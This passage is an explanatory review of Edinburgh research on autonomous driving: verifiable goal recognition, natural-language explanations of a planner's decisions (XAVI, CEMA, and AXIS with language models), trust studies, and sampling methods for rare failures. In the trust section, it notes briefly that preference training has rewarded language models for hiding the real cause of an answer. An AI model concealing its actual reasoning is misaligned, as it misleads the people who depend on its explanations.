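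GRIT's main advantage is that a program can prove properties of it. The team translated each tree into logical statements and used Z3, a solver that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions. To prove a property, they had Z3 search for a case in which it was false. If none exists, the property holds for every possible input. The check took an average of 65 milliseconds per tree.

At the T-junction, Z3 proved that GRIT always gives turning left the highest probability for a vehicle in the left-turn lane. The equivalent property failed for the straight-on lane. Z3 found a case in which the vehicle was 78 metres from its goal and angled slightly to the left, and GRIT assigned a probability of only 0.2014 to going straight on. The team accepted this as a sensible prediction and instead proved the weaker property that, for a vehicle in that lane, the probability of going straight on is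 always above 0.2.

In Z3's counterexample, the vehicle has a speed of zero and is still decelerating, which would hardly ever happen on a road. Z3 checks every combination of values, realistic or not, so the properties it proves are stronger than they need to be, and some of its counterexamples don't matter in practice.

The team also checked all 47 trees for broader properties. In 43 of them, being in the correct lane for a goal never lowered that goal's likelihood if everything else stayed the same. In 44 trees, when a vehicle had stopped at a junction with nothing stationary in front of it, an oncoming vehicle in its way never made turning across that lane less likely. These proofs cover only what the trees calculate from their inputs. They don't show that a prediction is correct, that the sensors measured the speed correctly or that the planner will react safely.

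GRIT needed separate trees for each location and assumed that the car could see every vehicle nearby. Cillian Brewitt, Massimiliano Tamborski and others in Albrecht's group addressed both weaknesses in *Verifiable Goal Recognition for Autonomous Driving with Occlusions* (2022). Their method, OGRIT, uses one tree for each type of goal, such as leaving a roundabout, and applies it wherever that type occurs. Before a tree uses a value that might be missing, such as the speed of an oncoming vehicle, it must check whether something is blocking the view of the relevant part of the road.

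The team trained and tested OGRIT on 11 junctions and roundabouts. Using the same trees at every location, OGRIT was more accurate than a version of GRIT that used only values the car could always observe. It was nearly as accurate as a version of OGRIT that had all the hidden information. A neural network was again the most accurate. OGRIT took 26 milliseconds per prediction and GRIT took 4.9, both fast enough for driving.

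In a test on a roundabout from a different dataset, OGRIT was reasonably accurate but less accurate than the neural network, especially late in each vehicle's journey. The team had reduced OGRIT to a single input, the angle between the vehicle's direction and the goal, because that input carried over best. The test therefore does not show how well the full trees would work in an unfamiliar place.

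Z3 proved that, for a vehicle that can go straight on or turn left, hiding the oncoming lane never makes OGRIT's prediction of the vehicle's goal more certain. The team also expected OGRIT to rate a stopped vehicle as more likely to turn right when the oncoming lane was hidden than when it was clear. Z3 found a counterexample in which another vehicle was stopped 8.5 metres ahead, which would explain the stop regardless of the oncoming traffic.

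### How realistic the assumptions are

IGP2's good results depend partly on how the team simulated traffic. The simulated drivers chose from the same manoeuvres that IGP2 uses to interpret them, so they rarely did anything the system couldn't represent. But when Brewitt and colleagues ran IGP2 on the drone recordings of real drivers, it found no route to the driver's true goal in 1% to 10% of cases, depending on the location. It gave the true goal a probability of zero in those cases, so the planner would not account for what the driver was about to do.

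IGP2 also needs each vehicle's current manoeuvre as an input. The team simulated a detector for this rather than building one, and it always gave the correct manoeuvre a probability of 0.9. A real detector would probably make more mistakes in the situations that matter, such as when a driver hesitates between two lanes.

The method assumes that drivers are nearly rational, but its formula allows for some inefficiency. If a distracted driver brakes for no reason, the driver's goal becomes harder to infer, but the method still works. The greater risk is a driver who behaves consistently but for a reason the system doesn't consider. Someone who slows down to look for a house number may closely resemble someone about to turn. GOFI allows for one such reason, a hidden object. OGRIT doesn't consider what the other driver can't see, though a driver may well slow down at a blind corner even when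 the self-driving car has a clear view of the road.

The list of goals is fixed too, and the tests on real traffic can't show how much this matters. Brewitt and colleagues discarded every vehicle that didn't reach one of the goals on their list, so every remaining driver had a goal the system could recognise. The paper on OGRIT suggests labelling a goal "unknown" when none of the listed ones fits well. That would be useful, because IGP2 uses Bayes' rule to divide all the probability among the listed goals, even when all of them are wrong.

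### Five AI and the driverless cars of 2026

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Interaction* (Ahmed, Brewitt and colleagues, 2022) describes Five AI as the Edinburgh group's partner in planning and prediction for driving. *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (Hawasly, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2022) gives the company's account. Five had a test vehicle on London's streets, but the paper mentions only simulated tests of IGP2 and GOFI. Hawasly and colleagues considered interpretability necessary but not sufficient for safe prediction.

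The partners were already starting to combine methods. *Flash* (Antonello, Dobre and colleagues, 2022) still used inverse planning to infer goals, but used small neural networks to predict how a vehicle's speed would change. On recordings of American motorway traffic, it predicted vehicles' paths as accurately as the best methods of the time. By then Five was concentrating on a cloud platform for developing and testing other companies' driving software, according to AP's *Germany’s Bosch buys British automated driving startup Five* (2022). Bosch, the German car-parts maker, bought the company, which had 140 employees, in April 2022.

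Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver by August 2026. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large learned model with two parts that interpret the scene. One combines data from cameras, lasers and radar for quick reactions. The other is a vision-language model for unusual situations, such as a burning vehicle ahead. Both feed the World Decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and generates possible routes for the taxi. A diagram in Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, also shows one decoder producing both the predictions and the driving actions.

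Neither account includes a step that lists other drivers' possible goals and compares their driving with the best route to each. Waymo's network may well represent goals internally, since they help to predict movement, but interpretable goal recognition like Edinburgh's doesn't appear to be part of the system. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that the company prefers a few large models to many specialised ones because they learn what is relevant from data instead of relying on "brittle human priors". IGP2's fixed lists of manoeuvres and goals are priors of this kind, and its failures on the drone recordings show how they can break.

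Waymo's system is more than one opaque network, though. Its model also produces explicit descriptions of objects and the road layout. A separate layer checks every route the system proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it. GRIT also relied on a part that engineers could check. Z3 proved in advance how GRIT would predict other vehicles' behaviour, whereas Waymo's layer examines the taxi's own route during the journey. Waymo says this layer uses AI too, and mentions no formal proofs about it.

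Waymo reports that its taxis have less than a tenth as many crashes causing serious injury as human drivers. This is the company's own figure, but it comes from driving on real roads, and no comparable figure exists for IGP2 or its successors. Waymo's result also casts doubt on Hawasly and colleagues' view that safe prediction has to be interpretable, unless its explicit representation of objects and road layouts counts as interpretable enough.

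Learned systems are also starting to take less time and hardware to train. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) presents a small network that drives using only cameras and takes less than a day to train on a single machine with eight processors. In one simulator it did better than Alpamayo 1, a model that NVIDIA trained on 80,000 hours of driving. Five AI's engineers could look up which goal IGP2 had attributed to another driver and why. A network that goes straight from camera images to driving may leave no such record to consult after a crash unless its developers build one in.

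## Explaining a vehicle's decision to people

IGP2, the planner that infers other drivers' goals, leaves a full record of how it chose a manoeuvre, but the record consists of simulated futures and scores that would mean little to a passenger. Between 2022 and 2025, Balint Gyevnar, Christopher Lucas, Shay Cohen and Stefano Albrecht worked with colleagues at Edinburgh to build three systems that turn this kind of information into answers in English. They tried all three on the question "Why did you change lane?"

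In a scenario from the tests of IGP2, a self-driving car is in the right-hand lane and needs to go straight on. Another vehicle cuts in from the left and slows down, which makes sense only if its driver is about to turn right at the next junction. The self-driving car moves to the left lane and passes it.

### Turning the planner's search into a sentence

*A Human-Centric Method for Generating Causal Explanations in Natural Language* (Gyevnar, Tamborski and colleagues, 2022) introduced XAVI, which builds its answers from the record of IGP2's search. It treats the passenger's question as a comparison between what the car did and what would have happened if, for example, it had gone straight on.

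XAVI first converts the search into a Bayesian network, a set of uncertain quantities and the probabilities that connect them. The quantities are the other drivers' goals and routes, the car's own actions, the rewards and the outcome, such as reaching the goal or colliding. XAVI calculates most of the probabilities for the car's actions by counting simulations. If the search began with a lane change in 24 of its 30 simulations, the lane change gets a probability of 0.8.

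To find the effects of the decision, XAVI compares the average rewards for the two courses of action:

$$\Delta \mathbf{R} = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{R} \mid \omega_F] - \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{R} \mid \omega_{CF}]$$

Here *ω*_F is what the car did, *ω*_CF is the alternative, and **R** lists the parts of the reward, such as driving time and smoothness. The answer begins with the part that differs most between the two.

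To find the causes, XAVI supposes in turn that another vehicle *i* has each of its possible goals *g* and routes *s*, and measures how far this shifts the probabilities of the car's own actions *ω*:

$$D^{i}_{g,s} = \sum_{\omega} p(\omega)\,\log_2 \frac{p(\omega)}{p(\omega \mid g, s)}$$

The behaviour with the smallest *D* best explains the car's choice. Suppose the planner changes lane with a probability of 0.8 overall, 0.9 if the other vehicle is turning right and 0.2 if it is going straight on. Then *D* is about 0.06 for turning right and 1.2 for going straight on, so XAVI gives turning right as the cause.

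XAVI uses grammar rules to assemble the sentence. For the lane change, it answered that the car would probably have reached its goal more slowly by going straight on, because the other vehicle would probably change to the right lane and then exit right.

Gyevnar and colleagues tested XAVI on this situation and on one at a junction, running ten simulations of each with varied starting positions and speeds. In some runs, when the two vehicles started close together, XAVI reported that going straight on would have led to a collision. But it gave the other vehicle's turn as the cause of both the collision and the slower journey. The turn explains the delay, but a collision would have more to do with the other vehicle cutting in. At the junction, XAVI reported that the car would have missed its goal by turning left and attributed this to another vehicle also turning left, when the actual reason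 was that left was the wrong way.

The measure of causes also fails when the planner predicts only one route for a vehicle, because *D* is then zero whether or not the vehicle affected the decision. A more reliable test would be to remove the vehicle, run the planner again and see whether the decision changes, but the researchers thought it might take too much computation.

XAVI's explanations are likely to be faithful because they come from the planner's own search, though Gyevnar and colleagues point out that they have no formal proof of this. The explanations leave out parts of the search, such as how it updated its scores from one simulation to the next.

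### Finding causes in simulated futures

Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, replaced the Bayesian network with CEMA. This method needs only a model that can simulate how the traffic might develop, not access to the planner's internals. To explain a lane change, CEMA goes back to a moment before it, simulates 100 alternative futures, and checks what the futures with a lane change have in common.

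The method is based on the counterfactual effect size model, a psychological theory by Tadeg Quillien and Lucas. According to the theory, people choose causes by imagining alternatives that are not too different from what happened. They regard something as an important cause if it varies with the outcome across these alternatives.

In an invented example, the 100 futures turn out like this:

| | Car changes lane | Car stays in lane |
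|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead slows down | 54 | 6 |
| Vehicle ahead keeps its speed | 8 | 32 |

The car changes lane in 90% of the futures where the vehicle ahead slows down and in 20% of the others. The correlation between the two events is

$$r = \frac{54 \times 32 - 6 \times 8}{\sqrt{60 \times 40 \times 62 \times 38}} \approx 0.71$$

Suppose a third vehicle, far behind, speeds up in 50 of the futures, and the car changes lane in 31 of those and in 31 of the other 50. The correlation is then zero, so the third vehicle doesn't belong in the explanation.

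Real traffic has many such features, including whether each vehicle accelerates, stops, turns or drives more slowly than the car. CEMA therefore uses logistic regression, which weights each feature by how much it helps to predict the lane change. It does this separately for the periods before and after the lane change began, because a behaviour can matter in only one of them.

CEMA explains the mechanism behind a decision, meaning what other vehicles did to bring it about, as well as its purpose. To find the purpose of a lane change, it compares the car's average rewards in possible futures with and without the change. If the car takes 12 seconds to reach its goal with a lane change and 15 without, the purpose was to save time. In the test, CEMA's first answer was that changing lanes would reduce the time to the goal. When asked why, its answer was that the other vehicle would be slower.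 When asked why again, its answer was that the other vehicle would slow down and turn right.

For these conversations, the researchers translated each question into code by hand, and a conventional program turned CEMA's results into grammatical sentences.

CEMA's answers agreed with the explanations that IGP2's developers had written for four traffic situations. Gyevnar and Albrecht were among those developers, so this was not an independent check. CEMA still found the main causes when the team put 20 vehicles in the lane-change situation, which produced 180 features. The weights also hardly changed when the team made the other drivers' possible goals and routes almost equally probable. This robustness is useful if the predictions are unreliable, but it also means that the weights show little about which future the planner predicted.

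A feature can also correlate with a decision because the decision affects the feature. One of CEMA's features is whether the other vehicle is slower than the car, on average, after the lane change begins. If the car stays behind the other vehicle, it has to slow to the same speed, so that vehicle is no longer slower. The lane change therefore partly causes the speed difference that CEMA gives as a reason for it.

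The team also described the four situations to GPT-3.5 and asked it to explain them. It failed on two, even with many hints. For the lane change, it answered that the car was probably avoiding a collision, and when prompted for more reasons, it suggested debris, a pothole or a preference for the left lane. The team counted this explanation as correct, but GPT-3.5 was guessing from the description and had no access to the planner. The most important factor for the planner was saving time.

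### A language model with a simulator

AXIS lets language models check their guesses using a driving simulator. In *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025) connected the models to the simulator through four commands. "Remove" takes a vehicle out of the scene, "add" puts in a new one, "whatif" makes a vehicle do something else from a given moment, and "what" looks up a vehicle's position and action at a given time.

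The model receives a text description of the road and every vehicle's movements, along with the passenger's question. It then chooses a command, the simulator runs the altered scene, and the model drafts an explanation from the result. This repeats until the model replies that it needs no more information, up to a limit of ten rounds. The average was about five. Finally, the model writes an explanation based on everything it has received.

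DeepSeek-R1's explanation for the lane change was that the car moved only to avoid the other vehicle. According to this explanation, the car stayed in its lane when the simulator stopped the other vehicle from cutting in, and removing that vehicle also made the lane change unnecessary. XAVI's developers had thought this test would take too much computation.

The team tested AXIS on ten situations with up to five vehicles. In five, everyone drove rationally, in two another driver behaved erratically, and in three a vehicle was hidden from view. The 22 questions included why the car had crashed. The five language models were GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.3-70B and an OpenAI reasoning model, listed as o4-mini in the results but as o1 in the description of the experiment. Models with up to seven billion parameters couldn't do the task and only copied text from the prompt.

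A sixth model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, compared each explanation with the researchers' own account of the situation and scored its correctness from 1 to 5. It also used the explanation to choose the car's goal and next action, each from four options. The table compares each language model's explanations without the simulator ("alone") and with AXIS.

| Model | Correctness, alone | Correctness, AXIS | Goal predicted, alone | Goal predicted, AXIS | Action predicted, alone | Action predicted, AXIS |
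|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 | 3.23 | 59% | 73% | 59% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 | 3.18 | 50% | 73% | 59% | 45% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 3.14 | 3.59 | 45% | 64% | 27% | 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 | 4.23 | 55% | 68% | 59% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 | 4.00 | 50% | 50% | 59% | 50% |

Gyevnár and colleagues report that AXIS raised perceived correctness by at least 7.7% for all five models (DeepSeek-R1's scores give about 7.3%) and goal prediction accuracy by at least 23% for four of them. These are relative gains on a small test. For GPT-4.1, a 23% gain means the judge got 16 of the 22 goals right instead of 13.

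Predictions of the next action improved for two models and got worse for three. With no explanation, the judge predicted 56% of the goals and 53% of the actions, so some explanations made its predictions worse. The paper appeared at AAMAS 2026, a conference on autonomous agents. Its original abstract called the action-prediction results "improved or comparable", but the later one in the research group's *Publications* list calls them only "comparable".

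The method of comparison also favours AXIS. Each model produced one explanation without the simulator but several with it, one per round, and the team reported the round that the judge scored highest for correctness and preference combined. Taking the best of about five attempts would raise the score even if the simulator didn't help. AXIS does less well when the scores are averaged over all rounds. When the car merged into a queue of traffic, GPT-4.1's average correctness fell from 3.33 without the simulator to 2.17 with it, and three of the five models did worse with AXIS. The team had also used three of the ten situations to decide what information to put in the prompts, choosing whatever raised the correctness score.

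Using a language model as the judge creates another difficulty. Claude 3.5 also scored explanations for detail, completeness, satisfaction and trust, and AXIS lowered this combined preference score for three of the five models. The researchers read the judge's reasons and found that it often marked explanations down for leaving out exact times and distances, which a passenger might not want. They plan to compare its scores with people's.

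AXIS has a sounder basis for its explanations than a language model working alone because it uses simulations to test what influenced the car's decision. If the car stays in its lane when another vehicle is removed, that vehicle did influence the decision. But the language model also chooses which experiments to run and describes the results in its own words, and AXIS does not check the final text against the simulations. In the seventh round, for example, Llama ran experiments unrelated to its earlier ones, usually by removing a vehicle it had not tested before, and then based its explanation on the latest result alone.

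The five models also gave different purposes for the same lane change. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini mentioned keeping up speed, which is close to the planner's reason, while Llama mentioned only avoiding a conflict or making room. A passenger would probably find either answer believable. Removing the other vehicle can't show which is right, because the car would stay in its lane under either explanation. The difference in rewards could help, and the simulator supplies the rewards, but the model can ignore them.

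### How people explain driving

People may not want the explanation that is easiest to compute. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024) showed 54 Americans short animations of traffic seen from above. Each person saw seven of the 14 situations. For each one, they described what a blue car did, explained why it did this to reach its goal and what had influenced it, and suggested changes to the scene that would have made it act differently.

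Even when participants only had to describe the car's actions, 138 of their 361 descriptions (38%) contained wording about purpose. One participant wrote that the car "waited at the crossing for pedestrians to cross". The researchers concluded that people naturally treat the car as an agent with goals. They counted these descriptions by searching for phrases such as "wait to", "need to" and "have to", but people use such phrases about machines without believing that machines want anything. The researchers acknowledge this, giving the example of someone whose car "doesn't want to start".

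A second group of 382 people rated 986 of the explanations, which did not include the plain descriptions. Each person rated 13 explanations of one situation. They rated explanations of purpose or influence slightly higher for quality than suggested changes to the scene. They also gave higher ratings to explanations that they thought referred more to the car's goals, whichever question the writer had been answering. This perceived reference to goals was the best predictor of quality among the features analysed.

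Earlier experiments had found that people prefer counterfactual explanations, which describe how things could have turned out differently. In one experiment, a program judged whether drivers were over the legal alcohol limit. Participants were more satisfied when told that a driver would have been under the limit after three drinks than when told that five drinks had put the driver over it. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that this preference may not extend to complicated systems that people think of as agents.

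A simpler explanation is the wording of their question. It was about which changes to the scene would alter the car's behaviour, and the answers don't explain well why the car acted as it did. The result therefore isn't evidence against XAVI, whose sentences are counterfactual in a different way. They keep the scene the same, change the car's action and describe the consequence. For example, "If it had gone straight on, it would have arrived later" conveys the car's purpose fairly directly.

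Half of the study's writers read about a "self-driving car" and half about a "car". The wording made no detectable difference to how good their explanations were or how much purpose raters found in them. However, the raters' questions always referred to a self-driving car, so the experiment can't show whether people want different explanations when a human is driving.

### Explanations and trust

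The type of explanation had little effect on trust in this study. Explanations of influence scored only slightly higher than suggested changes to the scene (a coefficient of 0.04). The difference for explanations of purpose was equally small and could have been chance. References to the car's goals again predicted higher scores. But the same person rated each explanation for purpose, quality and trust, so a good general impression could have raised all three ratings, as it did when Hosking's crowdworkers checked texts for errors.

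For the trust question, Gyevnar and colleagues asked people whether the explanation helped them judge when to trust the car and when not to. This measured only whether people thought it helped. The researchers point out that a satisfying explanation may not make anyone better at predicting what the car will do.

The CEMA study measured trust in self-driving cars more directly, with 200 participants. Each participant watched two of the four situations and rated ten explanations for each, drawn from five by CEMA and 25 of the best by people in the earlier group of 54. For half of the participants, the researchers put CEMA's explanations in bold and said the car had generated them.

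CEMA's explanations were rated about as highly as the human ones. Gyevnar and colleagues write that CEMA's were rated significantly higher when they were not highlighted, but the coefficients in their appendix show an advantage for CEMA only with highlighting. With highlighting, the estimated average ratings were 3.31 out of 5 for CEMA's explanations and 3.15 for the human explanations. Without it, they were 3.09 and 3.10. CEMA's small advantage may therefore have come from participants knowing that the explanation was the car's own.

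To measure trust, the researchers asked participants to rate their agreement with nine statements, such as "I feel safe relying on a self-driving car", on a five-point scale. Half answered before seeing the explanations and half afterwards. Those who answered afterwards averaged 0.11 points higher (2.96 compared with 2.85). Having used some form of automated driving was associated with a larger difference of 0.33 points.

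The researchers found the increase of 0.11 statistically significant, but their analysis treats each person's nine answers as independent. Someone who feels safe in a self-driving car will probably agree with several of the other statements too, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. Everyone in the second half had seen human explanations as well as CEMA's, so the increase can't be credited to CEMA alone. Several participants said they would rather the car drove cautiously than took more risk to save time, and a better explanation wouldn't necessarily change their minds.

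It is also unclear whether more trust would be good. Participants watched only drives in which the planner had judged the other drivers correctly. If IGP2 had misread the vehicle ahead, CEMA would still have produced a fluent account of the lane change, which might have reassured people who should have been worried. Tuning explanations for higher ratings could make this worse, since preference training has already rewarded language models for hiding the real cause of an answer. Gyevnar and colleagues also warn that a company could describe a crash in terms of what the car "wanted", which would draw attention away from its designers.

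A more useful experiment would show participants both sound and faulty decisions, each with an explanation, and then ask them to predict what the car would do next or decide whether to take over. Good explanations should raise trust in the sound decisions and lower it in the faulty ones. The AXIS tests already contain a suitable case, in which another driver stops at a junction as if to give way, then drives straight on and collides with the turning car.

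## Testing vehicles and robots for rare failures

Drivers rarely stop at a junction as if to give way and then drive into the turning car, so a developer could run many tests without seeing it happen. If a failure happened once in a million runs on average, three million runs would still have a 5% chance of producing none. A developer therefore needs about three million runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) calculate in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* that measuring a one-in-a-million rate to within about 1% would take ten billion simulations.

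A solver could prove properties of GRIT's decision trees for every input, but the neural networks that find vehicles in camera images are too complex for that. Ramamoorthy and his Edinburgh colleague Craig Innes have instead looked for ways to learn more from fewer tests.

### Turning a safety rule into a number

A pass or fail mark doesn't show how close a run came to disaster. Signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about quantities that change over time, supplies a number instead. In this language, "always stay more than 2 metres from the vehicle in front" becomes

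$$\square_{[0,T]}\,(d_t > 2)$$

where *d*ₜ is the distance at time *t* and the square means "at every moment from 0 to *T*". The margin at each moment is *d*ₜ − 2, and the margin of the whole run is the smallest of these. If the distances are 5, 3.2 and 2.4 metres, the margins are 3, 1.2 and 0.4, so the run's margin is 0.4. A further reading of 1.9 metres would make it −0.1, and a negative margin means that the car broke the rule. When a rule requires something to happen eventually, the run gets the largest margin, because one success is enough.

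Margins can help developers decide which tests to run. In *Automated Testing with Temporal Logic Specifications for Robotic Controllers*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2021) simulated a robot arm that had to bring its gripper within 5 centimetres of a cube in one second. They began with 50 cube positions spread evenly over the table and fitted a statistical model to predict the margin everywhere else. They then used the model to choose each new position where its predictions seemed least accurate or least certain.

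After 50 adaptively chosen tests, the model showed that the arm failed near the table's edges and in a small area close to its base, where it couldn't reach the cube without hitting itself. Random and evenly spaced tests had not yet revealed this pattern. But with only 10 to 30 tests, choosing them adaptively was hardly better than spacing them evenly.

### Making failures frequent

The 2022 study was about the probability of a failure, which a map of where a robot fails doesn't give. It examined a car that brakes automatically when its camera system detects a vehicle within 10 metres. Simulated images don't look enough like real ones to test such a system, so Innes and Ramamoorthy replaced the camera and detector with a perception error model, a small network that predicts how likely the real detector is to detect a vehicle, given the vehicle's type, position and rotation, and how much of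 it is hidden.

They trained the model on the detector's results for 37,498 vehicles and other obstacles in KITTI, a collection of real traffic images. It predicted the detector's misses only moderately well, scoring 0.78 where guessing would score 0.5. They don't report using separate images to train the detector and to measure its errors. If they used the same images, the detector would look more accurate than it would be on new roads.

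In an ordinary simulation, the software uses the error model's probability to decide at each step whether the car detects the vehicle ahead. Adaptive sampling instead takes the probability from a second network, called the proposal, which starts out behaving like the error model. After every 100 simulations, the software ranks the runs by margin and adjusts the proposal to make the missed detections in the most dangerous runs more likely. The next 100 runs therefore tend to come closer to a crash.

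The adjustment also gives more weight to runs that are more probable under the error model, but a run's probability is a product of many small numbers, so one run can outweigh all the others. The team reduced the differences by raising each weight to the power of 0.1. For example, weights of 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻³⁰ become 0.1 and 0.001.

After ten rounds, the proposal still noticed the vehicle 98% to 99.9% of the time at distances where a miss did no harm, but did so less and less often as the car approached the point where it had to brake. Crashes were now common, so the team had to correct for having caused them:

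$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i \prod_{t} \frac{p_{i,t}}{q_{i,t}}$$

Here *N* is the number of final runs, and *c*ᵢ is 1 if run *i* ended in a crash and 0 otherwise. *p* is the probability of what the detector did at time *t* under the error model, and *q* is the probability of the same behaviour under the proposal.

Suppose a car crashes if it misses an obstacle three times in a row, and the true chance of each miss is 1%. If the proposal raises that chance to 50%, about 100 of 800 runs will crash. Each crash counts as (0.01 / 0.5)³, or 0.000008, so the estimated chance of a crash is 100 × 0.000008 / 800. This is one in a million, the same as the true chance, 0.01³.

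In the experiment, the car followed another at 70 kilometres per hour, starting 15 metres behind, until the front car braked abruptly. A crash was defined as a distance of less than 2 metres between the windscreen camera and the front car. The table gives averages over ten repetitions.

| Method | Runs that crashed | Estimated crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary simulation | 0 of 10,000 | 0 |
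| Detector misses half of all obstacles | 77 of 100 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| The same, with more runs | 748 of 1,000 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Adaptive sampling | 52 of 100 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Making the detector miss half of all obstacles caused the most crashes, but these runs also contained many unnecessary misses at safe distances. Such runs were extremely improbable under the error model, so they contributed almost nothing to the estimate. The crashes from adaptive sampling were about 10⁶⁹ times as probable.

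Its estimate is one crash in 200 trillion runs, which is too rare to check by ordinary simulation. The standard error is three-quarters of the estimate. The 100 runs in the table exclude the thousand used to train the proposal, though even together these are very few runs for such a rare event.

Innes and Ramamoorthy also tried two other definitions of the margin. The smallest distance selects the run with the single closest approach, while a kind of average selects a run in which the car stayed close for longer. The choice of definition affected the early rounds of training, but the final estimates were all between 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ and 7 × 10⁻¹⁵.

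### Checking the method on traffic rules

Two years later, the same researchers tested adaptive sampling on failures common enough for ordinary simulation to estimate how often they occur. In *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024) simulated four seconds of motorway driving in which a car had to change lane to avoid a stationary obstacle while other vehicles cut in. The car used a laser-based detector, and a new error model covered mistakes about a vehicle's position as well as missed vehicles. The failures were violations of four rules from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic that other researchers had already translated into temporal logic.

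Their new method, adaptive multilevel splitting, does not change the detector's error rates. It starts with 250 ordinary runs and discards the 25 with the largest margins. It replaces each one by copying a more dangerous run up to the moment when that run's margin fell below the current threshold, then simulating the rest with new random errors. Since each stage keeps 90% of the runs, it multiplies the estimated probability by 0.9. The process continues until the threshold reaches zero, where violations begin. Software updates each margin as the run proceeds, which avoids recalculating the whole run every time.

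| Rule | 100,000 ordinary runs | Adaptive sampling | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 9.1 × 10⁻³ | 7.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.8 × 10⁻³ |
| Don't brake unnecessarily | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 7.6 × 10⁻²² | 1.5 × 10⁻³ |
| Don't hold up traffic | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 4.7 × 10⁻³ |
| Don't drive faster than traffic on the left | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ |

A version of adaptive sampling adapted from the braking study gave estimates that were wrong by a factor of more than a thousand on the first rule and about a billion billion on the second. On the rule about holding up traffic, its simulations produced more violations as training went on, but the estimated probability of a violation fell. The researchers think the proposal had learned to produce a few very unlikely violations and was missing the common ones.

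This casts serious doubt on the braking result. The error there may be much smaller, because braking for one vehicle is a simpler problem and the proposal had to account only for distance. But a method that misses the most common way to crash will underestimate the probability of a crash, and the braking study had no independent answer that would reveal such an error.

Splitting gave estimates close to those from ordinary simulation for three rules, but its estimate for the rarest violation was about seven times as high and varied widely between repetitions. The simulation figure for that violation is also uncertain, because it is based on only about five occurrences. Splitting was also sensitive to the number of runs discarded at each stage. With a poor choice, every run could end up with the same margin, so the software could not tell which were more dangerous.

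Splitting also saves less computation than the starting figure of 250 runs suggests. With a probability of 0.9 per stage, reaching a probability of 1 in 500 takes about 59 stages and about 1,475 partial reruns. The same number of ordinary runs would include about three violations. Splitting should be more useful for much rarer events, but its estimates for those are again hard to check.

### When the simulator or the rule is incomplete

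Even a perfect sampling method gives only the simulator's failure rate. The braking study's error model assumes that, for a given vehicle position and type, a miss in one image doesn't make a miss in the next more likely. Innes and Ramamoorthy illustrate how rare crashes are with a 99% accurate detector that must miss the vehicle in 20 images in a row for a crash to happen, which has a probability of 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. But glare, or whatever else hid the vehicle in one image, will often still be there a twentieth of a second later. If each miss made the next 90% likely, the probability would be 0.01 × 0.9¹⁹, or about 1 in 740.

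Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that the error model also leaves out weather and time of day. More precise sampling would therefore not reveal crashes caused by conditions such as low sun. If one drive in a thousand is into low sun, and the car crashes on one in a thousand of those drives, the overall crash rate is at least one in a million, which is 200 million times the estimate from the braking study.

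The error model cannot produce false alarms, in which the detector reports a vehicle that isn't there. A false alarm could make the car brake hard and cause the driver behind to hit it. Even if the simulator included false alarms, this collision would not break the 2-metre rule, which concerns only the vehicle in front and which even a car parked in a motorway lane could satisfy.

Hawasly and colleagues, a team from Five AI and its Edinburgh partners, explain why complete driving rules are hard to write. Under the Highway Code, British drivers should return to the left soon after overtaking but not cut in, and they have to judge what this means. The team's 2022 proposal for a safe driving stack, the chain of software from sensors to steering, builds some rules into the planner instead of only testing for them afterwards. Avoiding collisions and staying on the road are fixed limits, while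 comfort and progress are preferences. The planner solves a simplified problem first, then uses the answer as a starting point for the full one. A faster version uses a neural network to imitate this planner and a short calculation to correct the network's output, but it can lose its guarantees if the calculation doesn't finish in time.

The proposal combines such planners with interpretable prediction and perception error models. It describes parts that the team had tested separately and gives no failure rate for the whole system. Hawasly and colleagues warn that reliable components don't guarantee a safe system, because small errors in one part can interact with other parts.

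A high failure rate in simulation is easier to use than a low one because engineers can examine the failed runs and check whether the real car would fail in the same way. A low rate is convincing only if the simulator includes the situations that matter. One way to add such situations is to ask people who know about driving but can't program to describe them. Ramamoorthy's Centre for AI in Assistive Autonomy lists a 2025 system in which a language model turns these descriptions into test scenarios. Users succeeded 4.5 times as often when they could discuss the scenario with the system at length.

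A regulator who receives a failure rate also needs to know what the simulator left out. Ramamoorthy's national project, or "node", on governance and regulation ran from November 2020 to October 2024 with staff from five other universities, according to the University of Edinburgh's *current research projects*. Its aims include tools that help regulators and developers to study how systems fail and to manage the evidence, according to the university's *TAS Governance Node* page. Its grant also supported all three of Innes and Ramamoorthy's testing studies.

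### Robots that learn from their own simulators

A robot that keeps learning can behave differently after it has been tested. In a 2026 book chapter, Ramamoorthy, Innes and Yordan Hristov propose asking whether a robot will work as its makers promise, whether the makers know how it will fail, and what evidence they have about its behaviour after a failure. They argue that these questions are easier to answer if the robot's learned models have a clear structure and if experts or users take part in the training. SECURE, a 2025 system from Ramamoorthy's group, is one example of this approach. If someone asks for the Granny Smith apples and the robot doesn't know which those are, it can ask and learn from corrections.

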